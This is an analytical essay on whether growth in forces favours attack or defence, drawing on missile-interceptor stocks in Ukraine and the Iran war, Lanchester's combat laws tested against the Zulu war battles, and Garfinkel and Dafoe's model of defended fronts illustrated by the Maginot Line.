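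Park estimates that, under current delivery schedules, Patriot and THAAD stocks will need three years or more to return to their prewar levels. Stocks of the SM-3 and SM-6, which warships fire, will need about two. The manufacturer makes around 650 Patriots of the latest type a year, and about half go to other countries. It plans to raise production to 2,000 a year, but a new order takes about three years to produce its first missile. Army Times reports that Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst, told the BBC that the government had paid in 2023 for the missiles arriving in 2026.

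The United States could therefore afford a poor cost-exchange ratio against Iran and still run short of interceptors. In July its army awarded a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots, but these will not arrive in time for a battery that needs interceptors this winter. Nitze's test concerns what each side can afford to build, but in a short war their existing stocks matter more.

A shortage also weakens the defence before interceptors run out. CSIS warns that commanders may have to take more risks, for example by saving interceptors for the most dangerous threats. With P at 0.8, a crew that fires one interceptor at each missile instead of two makes its supply last twice as long, but lets through 20% of the missiles instead of 4%.

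### Ukraine's ballistic missile defence

Ukraine depends on Patriot interceptors to stop Russian ballistic missiles, but it gets them from allies who need them too. About 600 had reached Ukraine since the war began in 2022, according to CSIS. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV* cites an estimate that the United States and its allies fired more than that in the first days of the war with Iran.

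Ukraine's success rate was already low before that war began. In October 2025 it was about 15%, after Russia had changed its missiles' flight paths, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*. The rate rose to nearly 40% in January 2026 and fell to 17% in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), which helps publish the monitor, suggests that a delivery of Patriots may have caused the rise, and thinks the fall was probably due to interceptor shortages after heavy use against Iran. In July Ukraine stopped 28% of 123 ballistic missiles (Welsch, 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIX*).

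The sources disagree sharply about the interception rate in March. Hindustan Times says Ukraine boasted of intercepting about 70% of ballistic missiles that month. Welsch gives about 35% of 42, even though he works largely from Ukrainian air force reports. He thinks under-reporting could make his rates too low by less than 5%, which is far too little to explain the gap. The higher figure might cover a different period, or only the missiles that Patriot crews fired at, but neither source explains it. Welsch's figure is safer because he publishes his method and his other results for early 2026 are similar. It also implies a smaller summer decline, from 35% in March to 28% in July, whereas Hindustan Times reports a fall from 70% to 20%.

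On 1 August Ukraine shot down one of 27 ballistic missiles, President Zelensky said at the time. On the night of 5 August it shot down none. By 7 October it had ten Patriot interceptors left, a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post, according to Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph*. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) puts the interception rate for October at 7%.

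Figures for the whole autumn are similar. Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, according to UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці*. It stopped eight in September, eleven in October and seven in November. The air force does not publish launch numbers, so the 331 is an independent research group's estimate for 83 days.

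Ukraine received an average of about twelve Patriot interceptors a month in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Receives Only 12 Patriot Missiles a Month, According to The Independent*. Stopping seven to eleven missiles a month is about as much as anyone could expect from twelve interceptors. The 8% interception rate therefore probably reflects the supply of Patriots more than their quality. If Russia had launched twice as many missiles, Ukraine would have stopped about the same number and the rate would have halved.

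New production won't close the gap soon. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 65 Iskander-M missiles a month, Welsch reports. Firing two interceptors at each would take 1,560 a year, more than twice the manufacturer's annual output of the latest Patriot interceptor for all its customers. On 30 October the United States approved the sale of 500 Patriots to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, but Zelensky has warned that they may not start to arrive for several years. Even when a European country is willing to give up its Patriots, Washington has to approve the transfer.

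### Cheap interceptors and guns

Ukraine did much better against drones. It stopped 80% of 5,298 long-range drones in October 2025 and 90% of 6,462 in March 2026. Welsch found that the number that got past the defences fell from 1,077 to 671, and the number of places hit from 979 to 515. On 23 and 24 March, Russia launched 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours, the largest attack of the war up to that point. The interception rate for drones did not fall during the month's two biggest waves, and it was higher by day than by night.

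Ukraine can make many of its own anti-drone weapons. In March, when Russia was launching about 210 drones a day, Zelensky said that Ukrainian companies could produce 2,000 interceptor missiles and drones a day. If that is right, Ukraine could build more than nine interceptors for every drone Russia launched, while it receives about one Patriot interceptor for every ten ballistic missiles. One Russian drone in ten still got through, which suggests that the difficulty is now finding drones and getting an interceptor to them in time.

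These results give some support to Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that growth might eventually favour defence against drones, but they don't test it. A test would require both sides to grow at the same rate while their equipment stayed the same. In Ukraine, the number of attacking drones rose by about a fifth while the defender was rapidly adding new kinds of interceptor.

The advantage also depends on the drones staying slow. Russia has begun to replace propeller-driven drones with jet-powered ones, the latest of which fly roughly three times as fast. The overall interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, so about 160 more drones got through than at the June rate. Zelensky said that by late November Ukraine was stopping about 70% of the jet-powered drones (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026). Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some Russian drones had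 become too fast for their interceptor drones.

Guns are another cheap defence. Ukraine uses the Gepard, a tank with anti-aircraft guns, and Sweden plans to supply truck-mounted guns that can hit drones up to 12 kilometres away. Welsch calls guns a central part of Ukraine's air defence but does not give their success rate separately. They can protect only what lies within their short range. In cities, shells that miss are also dangerous when they fall, a drawback CSIS notes with an American rapid-fire gun.

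The United States went into the war with Iran without enough cheap interceptors. Its forces and those of the Gulf states shot down drones with guns on helicopters and aeroplanes, and with air-to-air missiles that sometimes cost $1 million each. A missile at that price costs 20 times as much as a $50,000 drone, but a quarter as much as a Patriot interceptor. In its earlier campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, the American navy also came to use fewer expensive interceptors as its crews became better at shooting down drones and missiles with cheaper weapons, according to CSIS.

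Nobody yet has a cheap interceptor that reliably stops ballistic missiles. A group of European companies hopes to build one for a quarter of the price of a Patriot and to start testing it in 2027, but one analyst told Hindustan Times that the project was "a moon shot". Patriot's manufacturer plans a smaller version at half the price, which could enter production in 2028. The only reported successes of experimental American and Israeli lasers have been against drones.

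### Striking first, and having less to hit

A defender can also destroy missiles before launch, which leaves more interceptors for each remaining missile. In the table above, a defender with 200 interceptors suffers forty hits from 200 missiles but only four from 100, so destroying half the missiles on the ground prevents nine-tenths of the hits. Destroying a launcher may also prevent every later launch from it.

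The United States and Israel bombed Iran's launchers and the entrances to its underground missile bases, and claimed that this cut its missile fire by as much as 90%, according to Hindustan Times. The fall in launches fits that claim, but Iran may also have been saving missiles for a longer war, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the bombing caused. The bombing never fully stopped the launches, even though the attackers controlled the skies and had excellent surveillance.

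Ukraine has less to strike with, and has concentrated on factories, air bases and depots. In March it hit a plant in Bryansk that makes electronics for missile guidance. Welsch thinks destroying component production is the most effective way to reduce the ballistic missile threat in the short term. But he also reports an estimate that Russia had raised Iskander output by about 10% by August, partly by pausing work on another missile. The increase might have been larger without the strikes.

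Against China, striking first might be more dangerous than running out of interceptors. American forces would have to bomb the Chinese mainland, and China could retaliate against the United States itself. The branch of the Chinese military that controls its conventional missiles also controls its land-based nuclear ones, so Chinese leaders might think the Americans were trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

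Hardening, hiding and spreading out targets lowers Q, the remaining term in the formula, by making a missile that gets through less likely to destroy anything important. Halving Q halves the expected hits whatever the size of the attack, and it uses no interceptors. American forces in the Pacific are practising dispersal, but a city or a large power station can't move. Ukraine's energy minister has asked for protective structures and small, scattered heating plants, as well as more Patriots.

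## Numbers against better-armed defenders

A soldier with a good rifle can keep firing until somebody stops him, whereas an interceptor destroys at most one missile. Anyone the soldier shoots early in a battle does no damage later. Around the start of the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester showed that the value of numbers therefore depends on how many fighters can attack the enemy at once. When all of them can, a modest increase in attackers cancels a large advantage in weapons.

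### The square law and the linear law

Let A and D now stand for the numbers of attackers and defenders still fighting. Suppose that everyone can fire at anyone on the other side, that each attacker puts u defenders out of action per minute, and that each defender puts v attackers out of action. Then

dA/dt = −vD

dD/dt = −uA

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives a simple rule from these equations. Dividing one by the other gives uA dA = vD dD, and integrating gives

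uA² − vD² = constant

A force's strength is its effectiveness per fighter multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the damage it does each minute and halves the enemy fire each member faces. The difference between the two sides' strengths never changes sign, so the side that starts stronger wins if both fight to the end.

If attackers outnumber defenders n to 1, the two terms are equal when v/u = n². To match the attackers, defenders outnumbered three to one must each be nine times as effective, and those outnumbered ten to one must each be a hundred times as effective. Attackers can offset a tenfold disadvantage in weapons if they outnumber the defenders by about 3.2 (√10) to one.

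The result changes if the larger force has to fight in separate groups. Suppose 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders who are three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the attackers win and have 1,000 left. If the defenders can fight them in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, the defenders win and have about 577 left. MacKay shows that splitting the attackers into N such groups divides their fighting strength by N.

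Now suppose that fighters can only meet one to one, as they might in a narrow gateway, while everyone else waits behind. If k duels are under way, attackers fall at a rate of vk and defenders at a rate of uk. The k cancels, and

uA − vD = constant

Under this linear law, defenders outnumbered ten to one need weapons only ten times as effective to match the attackers.

The linear law also describes artillery that fires into an area without seeing its targets, because doubling the number of people in the area doubles a shell's chance of hitting someone. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) follows the usual division by applying the linear law to hand weapons and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. But a force can partly choose which law it fights under. In MacKay's example, tanks that spread out and hide at the edge of a wood make the enemy fire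 blind, and each doubling of the area they occupy halves the effect of that fire.

### Isandlwana

Britain invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa in January 1879. Its infantry carried the Martini-Henry, a rifle that a trained man could fire ten to twelve times a minute. Most Zulu soldiers carried stabbing spears and cowhide shields, and some had old muskets but shot them badly.

Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, camped at Isandlwana on 20 January. He neither dug in nor drew his wagons into a defensive ring, which he said would take a week. At dawn on the 22nd he marched away with about 2,800 men to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding a few miles from the camp. After reinforcements arrived, the camp had about 1,800 defenders, including some 600 regular infantry. The Zulu army had more than 20,000 men, of whom between 10,000 and 15,000 fought.

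In March, The London Gazette printed evidence from Captain Essex, who survived. One company was on a hill about 1,200 yards from the camp, and a section of it was another 500 yards to the left. The men were in extended order, with gaps between them. When Essex reached them around noon, the Zulus in front were hardly advancing but were moving fast around the British left. A few minutes later, another officer told him that a fresh body of Zulus had appeared in the rear.

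This was the standard Zulu formation, in which the centre engaged the enemy while two "horns" ran around the sides. Rifle volleys pinned the centre down for about an hour. But the British line had open ends. When the men on its right withdrew, they exposed the companies next to them, and the Zulus got behind the line. The British had far too few men to form a closed ring that far from the camp. Even a ring 400 yards from the middle of the camp would have been about 2,500 yards long, with one regular infantryman every four yards.

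A rifle's advantage over a spear is much smaller at arm's length than at 400 yards. Once the Zulus reached the British on open ground, several of them could attack each soldier from different sides. The Zulus killed more than 1,300 defenders and lost between 1,000 and 3,000 of their own men.

Many writers blame the defeat on a shortage of ammunition. Essex said that the companies that had been fighting longest were running short, and that he sent more out by mule cart and by hand. Some historians who have studied finds from the battlefield think that the men on the far right probably ran out but that most of the firing line did not. The Zulus captured about 400,000 rounds in the camp, so any shortage came from having to carry ammunition so far to the firing line.

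### Rorke's Drift

That afternoon 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus from the army's reserve, who had missed the main battle, attacked a British supply post about ten kilometres away at Rorke's Drift. Its commander, Lieutenant John Chard, had a little over an hour's warning. Chard's *Official Report of the Defence of Rorke's Drift* describes how the garrison linked a storehouse and a hospital with walls of maize bags. Shortly before the attack, about 100 horsemen and a company of African auxiliaries fled. Chard decided the line was now too long for his remaining men, so he started an inner wall of biscuit boxes to give them a shorter line to fall back to.

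Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts the garrison at 140 men on a 300-yard perimeter, or about one man every two yards. Other counts give about 155 men. The first 500 or 600 Zulus ran at the south wall and got within 50 yards before rifle fire from the wall and the storehouse stopped them. Most then went around to the other side, where bushes gave them cover almost up to the wall.

In his later *Account to Queen Victoria*, Chard says that the Zulus would rise out of the bushes together, rush the wall, and try to seize the defenders' rifles and climb over. Within moments they would return to the bushes, then try again after a short pause. The defenders thus fought a large force in a series of separate rushes, much as in MacKay's example. The wall also protected them at close quarters, because a Zulu had to climb over it to use his spear properly and only those in front could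 try.

The defenders gave up ground several times, but each new line was shorter. They fell back behind the biscuit boxes at about six o'clock. In the burning hospital, men who had run out of ammunition held a doorway with bayonets while others got the patients out. That fight at the doorway is about as close to the linear law as a real battle comes. At the other end of the post, the defenders retreated from one wall of a cattle pen to the next, and the wall they had left was too high for the Zulus to fire over effectively. They built a last redoubt of maize bags, where the wounded could shelter and riflemen could fire over the heads of the men in front.

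The Zulus withdrew before dawn. About 350 of them were dead, possibly including wounded men whom British patrols killed the next morning, and the garrison had lost 17. At that ratio, the Zulus would have lost about 3,200 men, or roughly their whole force, in killing all 155 defenders. But the garrison could not have kept up that ratio, because only 900 of the 20,000 rounds in its reserve were left, or about six for each man.

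Factors other than the walls could also explain the result. The Zulus had marched some 30 kilometres that day, had hardly eaten for two days, and were attacking without their king's permission. They gave up after losing about one man in ten, whereas in Lanchester's equations neither side gives up. Rorke's Drift was also a small battle. In March, however, a British force only slightly larger than the Isandlwana garrison fought about 20,000 Zulus at Kambula from behind wagons and earthworks, and won easily. But it had six field guns, compared with two at Isandlwana, and its commander knew the attack was coming.

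| Battle | Defenders | Attackers | Attackers per defender | Advantage needed under the square law | Defenders killed | Attackers killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana | about 1,800 | 10,000 to 15,000 in the fighting | 6 to 8 | 31 to 69 times | over 1,300 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Rorke's Drift | about 155 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 19 to 26 | 375 to 666 times | 17 | about 350 |
| Kambula | about 2,270 | about 20,000 | 9 | 78 times | 29 | 785 to 2,000 |

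By the square law, Rorke's Drift should have been by far the hardest of the three to hold. It is more plausible that the rifle alone gave the British a large advantage only at a distance, and that the walls preserved much of that advantage when the Zulus got close.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester's laws fit records of land battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that compiles such records, lists nine tests of the laws in *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). None of them established the square law or, with any confidence, the linear one. The institute's director, Christopher Lawrence, adds that Lanchester did not think his equations applied to ground combat. Lawrence calls the tests independent, but all of them used his institute's data, and seven concern the same two Second World War battles, the Ardennes and Kursk.

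The individual results are still discouraging. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit the square law as a single battle. It did fit as three square-law battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but a model with constant casualties fitted too. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition models of the Ardennes campaign*, used data on the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither law fitted. At Kursk, according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law predicted German strength less accurately than a flat line at the average would have. That paper proposes a rival model, so its comparison may be biased, but its model and the square law performed about equally well in one of three tests on American forces at Iwo Jima.

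Iwo Jima is the best-known success for the square law. J. H. Engel claimed in 1954 that the battle verified the law, but he had daily figures only for the American side, which makes a good fit much easier to get.

Lanchester also thought that modern firearms had moved warfare from the linear law to the square law. If so, the relation between the two sides' numbers and their losses should have changed, but the Dupuy Institute found no significant change between battles of 1600–1900 and those of 1904–1991.

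The exponent can also be estimated from battle data. If strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers to the power α, the square law has α = 2 and the linear law has α = 1. MacKay reports an analysis of a range of battles that implies an α of about 0.7. Attackers would then need about 27 times the numbers to cancel a tenfold advantage in weapons. That would strongly favour well-armed defenders, but the best-fitting values vary so much between battles that MacKay thinks the model is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

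He is not surprised by the poor fit. The square law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and people rarely keep accurate daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe many small engagements, most of them involving only part of each army. This explanation has some merit, although it also makes the law hard to refute. The tests show that nobody should use the square law to forecast a campaign, but they don't rule out that fighting strength grows with the square of numbers when everyone can fire at once. Outnumbered commanders try hard to avoid fighting under those conditions.

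### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers often use a simpler rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to succeed. Under the linear law, this would mean a defensive position makes each defender three times as effective, and under the square law nine times.

American analysts argued at length over the rule in the 1980s, when they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union and its allies could overrun Western Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts how the political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule and the analyst Joshua Epstein attacked it, citing battle data that the historian Trevor Dupuy had collected. Mearsheimer then questioned the data, and Dupuy defended it in a 1989 article, after which the journal's editors ended the exchange. The broader issue was whether a ratio of forces can measure military power at all, or whether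 analysts have to model how a battle unfolds.

Some of the disagreement comes from applying the three-to-one rule at different scales. The Dupuy Institute discusses figures showing that Soviet forces did not outnumber German ones by more than three to one until late in 1944, when they had already been advancing for well over a year. That refutes the rule for whole armies but not for a single point of attack, where an army with no overall advantage can still gather three times the defender's strength.

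Another version of the rule concerns casualties. *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (Lawrence 2009) traces this version back as far as a 1958 US Army manual, which told exercise umpires to assign each side casualties in inverse proportion to its combat power. When the institute compared three forms of this rule with data from 628 battles, the data looked mostly like noise and supported none of them.

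### Biddle on how armies use their forces

If neither numbers nor weapons predict results well, something else must matter a great deal. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that it is force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has. His 2004 book *Military Power*, as summarised in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), sorts earlier theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment. Biddle says that the usual measures of military capability predict the results of wars no better than a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the closest of the prominent forecasts of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, and most were more than ten times the actual number.

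Biddle argues that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal to move in a mass across open ground. Armies that have succeeded since then have used what he calls the modern system, in which small units move independently from cover to cover while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and commanders hold troops in depth and in reserve. An army that does this well loses little of its strength to the enemy's better weapons, while one that does it badly may lose its men before their numbers have any effect. Extra numbers can therefore be decisive or almost useless, depending on how both sides fight.

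He tests this on three cases that ought to favour the rival theories, according to a review in the Washington Examiner. In 1918 the Germans broke through on the Somme after years of failed attacks like it. In 1944 the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood. The third case is the Gulf War. He also uses statistics and computer simulations, and the reviewer thinks force employment does better than its rivals throughout.

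Biddle's argument is vulnerable to hindsight, since it is easy to call the winner's tactics good once the result is known. Tactics are also harder to assess before a war than tanks are to count. And Biddle studied armies fighting over territory, so his results may not apply to other kinds of conflict. But the Zulu war supports him unusually well. The British army had the same rifles at Isandlwana and Rorke's Drift, on the same day, yet it held Rorke's Drift and lost at Isandlwana, where it was less heavily outnumbered.

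### Limiting how many attackers can fight

A defender can fight from behind a barrier that only some of the attackers can reach at a time. Suppose that at most m attackers can fight at once, that others immediately replace those who fall, and that every defender can fire throughout. While more than m attackers remain, defenders fall at a constant rate of um, however long the queue behind. Combining this stage with the square law for the last m attackers, the defenders win if

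v/u > m(2A − m)/D²

The table gives the advantage that 100 defenders need when they fight one to one, when they face at most 100 attackers at a time, and when all the attackers can fight at once.

| Attackers | One to one | At most 100 at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 times | 19 times | 100 times |
| 2,000 | 20 times | 39 times | 400 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 199 times | 10,000 times |

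With a limit in place, defenders facing ten times as many attackers need about ten times the advantage, as under the linear law, rather than the hundred times they would need without it. MacKay reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. When a large force meets a small but far more effective one, the small force has plenty of targets while most of the large force can't use its weapons. The small force can then win at least the early part of a battle it would lose under the square law, though it may still lose the final part.

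Numbers still matter even when there is a perfect limit on how many attackers can fight at once. Defenders have to stop every attacker in the queue, so the advantage in quality and the ammunition they need both grow with the number of attackers. A fixed advantage in quality will therefore fail eventually. It lasts much longer behind a wall, and longer still if the attackers become demoralised, but defenders couldn't count on demoralising attackers who don't tire or fear death, such as copied AI agents.

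The limit also depends on the attackers' weapons. At Rorke's Drift, Zulus on the hill behind the post fired constantly over its walls from soon after the attack began, and the barricades did not limit how many of them could shoot. Chard says their fire was badly aimed but still caused heavy losses and forced his men back behind the biscuit boxes. Trained men with good rifles on that hill might well have ended the defence, and the Zulus had captured about a thousand Martini-Henry rifles at Isandlwana that day.

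## Gaps in a defended front

The garrison at Rorke's Drift had about one man for every two yards of wall, so the Zulus could not find an unguarded stretch. An army on a long border seldom has enough soldiers for that. It can spread them thinly along the whole border, or mass them in a few places and leave others open. An attacker who can choose where to strike, and keep the choice secret, may therefore break through even though the defender would win any fight between equal forces.

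### The invasion model

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a small model of this problem, in which an attacking army of size A faces a defending army of size D along a front with N points where the attacker might strike. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times as many troops there as the defender has. M is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point, because troops packed more tightly get in each other's way, risk hitting one another and make a better target for artillery. The attacker's success, S, is the number of troops who get past the line, since they can then seize territory or attack the remaining defenders from the side and rear.

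The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, and no reinforcements arrive during the battle. Under these assumptions, the defender does best to spread its army evenly, with D/N at each point, and the attacker does best to send the full M to as many points as it can. Neither side could gain by changing its plan alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. At each point the attacker loses B troops for every defender, and whoever is left gets through. Adding up all N points gives

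E[S] = Σ max{0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)}

where aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. It equals M at the points that get a full force, whatever remains at the next one, and zero at the rest.

In an example with ten points along the front, the breakthrough ratio is 2 and the maximum concentration is 1. If each army has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. The table gives the results for larger armies.

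| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers lost at each | Force that breaks through | Share of the attacking army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

Growth in both armies produces offensive-then-defensive scaling, which means that it favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both armies are small, growth lets the attacker break through at more points and get a larger force past the front. But the front stays the same length, so growth also puts more defenders at every point, and eventually the attacker can't achieve the two-to-one ratio needed to break through at any of them.

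As with the warship, the result depends on how one measures success, because the share of the attacking army that breaks through falls throughout. But an invader usually needs a force of a certain size beyond the front, so the number of attackers who break through is the better measure here.

The ratio-for-success measure shows a similar pattern. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 units against 1 defending unit, 1.8 against 2, 5 against 4, and 10 against 4.5. Doubling the defence from 1 unit to 2 therefore increases the army the attacker needs by less than a third, while doubling it again to 4 almost triples the army needed.

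Growth on the attacker's side alone has a very different effect on a thin front and a full one. Against two defending units, an attacker who doubles from two units to four also doubles the force that breaks through, from 1.2 to 2.4. Against five, no number of attackers gets anybody through, because they can never bring more than one unit to a point. The front closes once

D ≥ N × M/B

and attackers beyond that limit just queue behind the others, as they would at a narrow gateway.

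That would be a remarkably strong defence, but it depends on the fighting lasting only one round. Half a unit of defenders at a point destroys one unit of attackers but is itself destroyed, so a second wave at the same point gets through unopposed unless the defender has moved more troops there first. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the basic mechanism still holds with reinforcements and a more realistic rule for losses. This is plausible if both sides can reinforce at about the same speed, but it may not hold if the defender is slow to notice which points are under attack.

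### How many troops a front needs

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs some minimum number of troops for each mile of front, now known as a force-to-space ratio. If the defender has fewer, the attacker can mass against weak points or gaps and break through easily. Larger armies on both sides could therefore make a border safer. John Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate how large a force the Western allies needed to stop a Soviet invasion.

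Stephen Biddle and colleagues produced a much more detailed model in 1991, with several dozen parameters. It also implies that extra troops on both sides help the attacker take territory when forces are small and hinder it when they are large. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this agreement as support for their own result. It does suggest that the result doesn't just come from their simplifications, but it is weaker evidence than a record of real battles would be. They also cite Johnson and MacKay's suggestion that defence may be harder in conflicts between small societies, such as groups of hunter-gatherers, than between countries. That would fit the model, since a small group can't guard every approach to its camp.

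The main historical example is the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. A long disinformation campaign left the German army unsure where the landing would be, so it had to divide its forces among several plausible sites. The Allies then greatly outnumbered the Germans on the beaches they chose. Even so, landing from the sea was so hard that the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders. They may also have been close to the maximum useful concentration of forces, since troops and vehicles clogged Sword Beach even though the landing was spread over five beaches and several waves.

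Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that with much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site comfortably. With much smaller armies, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland. Nobody can test this, but the example shows that an attacker can enlarge the front without adding soldiers, since the disinformation raised N, the number of points the Germans believed they had to cover.

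### Four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from invasions to any attack surface made up of separate routes, and apply the same scheme to undiscovered software flaws. They give four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can also arise without them.

Under local defence superiority, almost nothing gets through a point that the defender covers as fully as possible. Suppose a new weapon removes this advantage, so that B in the ten-point example falls from 2 to 0.8. As both armies grow, the force that breaks through now rises to about three units when each army has six, then falls to two when each has ten. Adding more defenders doesn't reduce it further, because every point is already full, so growth no longer reduces the breakthrough to almost nothing.

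Defensive saturation means that, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully. If it can't, the later phase in which growth favours the defender may never come. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to be such a case.

Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker can bring far more to at least one point than the defender has there. Without it, the attacker never gets through, so growth has no early phase that helps the attacker. A defender can prevent gap exploitation by finding out where the attack will come. In the ten-point example, stopping a one-unit army takes half a unit if the defender knows which point it will strike, and five units otherwise.

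Knowing the attacker's plan helps the defender less as the attacking force grows. If the attacker has four units and strikes four points, a defender who knows the plan needs two units instead of five. If the attacker has ten units and strikes everywhere, knowing the plan saves no troops. Good intelligence can therefore replace coverage mainly when the attacker can strike only a few places at once.

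The last condition, aggregative success, means that the attack achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at every point. One breakthrough may not be enough if the attacker needs to hold several crossings at the same time, or if the defender has reserves that can surround the few who get through. A thin defence then does better than the model implies. In other cases the attacker doesn't need to break through anywhere, because it can shell a city from its own side of the border or starve it by blockade.

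### When the attack surface grows

New tactics can undo defensive saturation. Suppose each army has five units and the ten-point front is closed. The attacker then builds vehicles that can cross a marsh, which opens ten more points. The defender now has a quarter of a unit at each of twenty points. The attacker strikes five of them, loses half a unit at each, and gets 2.5 units through, half its army. To close the front again, the defender must double its army to ten units.

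Whether the defender can keep up depends on how fast the attack surface grows compared with the two armies. In the table below, the attack surface (N) stays fixed, grows in step with the armies, or grows faster than they do.

| Size of each army | Force through, N fixed at 10 | Force through, N doubles with each doubling of the armies | Force through, N quadruples with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
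| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 (10 points) | 1.2 (10 points) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 (20 points) | 3.2 (40 points) |
| 8 | 0 | 4.8 (40 points) | 7.2 (160 points) |

If N grows in proportion to the armies, the defence stays equally thin. Six-tenths of the attackers always get through, so the number who get through doubles each time the armies double. If N grows faster than the armies, the share who get through also rises, reaching nine-tenths in the last row. The defender keeps the same two-to-one advantage at every point, but that advantage helps less and less.

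Attackers can get a similar effect by lowering B or by raising M, for instance by learning to fit more troops into the same space. The defender can also change N. The garrison at Rorke's Drift did this when it fell back behind the biscuit boxes, and an army can do it by flooding low ground or retreating to a shorter line.

The model treats all points along the front as alike, but points along a real border differ. A sensible defender puts fewer troops where the ground looks impassable. If that ground turns out to be passable, an attacker who crosses it meets the thinnest part of the defence.

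### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line, a string of large underground forts with guns in armoured turrets, along its border with Germany in the 1930s. France had about 40 million people to Germany's nearly 70 million, and forts could hold a border with fewer soldiers. The line was supposed to protect Alsace and Lorraine from a surprise attack during the two or three weeks France needed to call up its reservists. It was also meant to push any German offensive north into Belgium, where the French planned to meet it with their best mobile divisions, alongside British and Belgian troops.

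The line of forts was weaker along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to historical accounts in which cost was a significant reason. Other reasons were the wet ground in Flanders and the industrial towns that ran right up to the frontier. Belgium was also an ally until 1936, and might have taken a wall along its border as a sign that France would abandon it.

The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, lay between the strongest forts and the armies in the north. French commanders thought that a large army could cross it, but too slowly to surprise them. They expected the Germans to need more than a week before they could attack across the river Meuse on the far side.

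Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its northern armies advanced into the Netherlands and Belgium as the French expected, and the French and British moved north to meet them. The main force of about 45 divisions, including seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions, went through the Ardennes. It faced two French armies with fewer than twenty divisions in total, many made up of older reservists with little training. The Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the armies in Belgium.

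The Allies had about as many divisions as the Germans overall and could have resisted much more strongly at Sedan, but their reserves were in the wrong places. The French Seventh Army had been in reserve near Reims, roughly 100 kilometres from Sedan, until General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, reassigned it to the far end of the line and rushed it towards the Netherlands. Some 35 divisions stood in or behind the Maginot Line, facing fewer than twenty German ones. France also had three armoured divisions in reserve, but its commanders sent them in separately and late. Winston Churchill recalled asking Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was and being told there was none.

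The forts themselves did fairly well. The Germans took one small, isolated fort near the western end in May. In June, after France withdrew many of the troops who fought between the forts, the Germans broke through in the Saar and across the Rhine. Most of the large forts still held out until the armistice, and their garrisons surrendered on orders. Similar forts in the Alps stopped an Italian invasion.

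The French wanted the Germans to go around the Maginot Line, which is why many historians reject the popular story that the French hid behind a wall and the Germans walked around it. The French misjudged which route the main force would take, and they had sent away the troops who could have corrected the mistake. The American historian Ernest May blames French and British leaders for not asking what their intelligence about German movements might mean. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser stresses how risky the German plan was, with columns of vehicles jammed on narrow forest roads where bombers could have destroyed them. Critics of the line reply that it used up money and soldiers that France needed for aircraft and mobile forces, and that it encouraged passive thinking.

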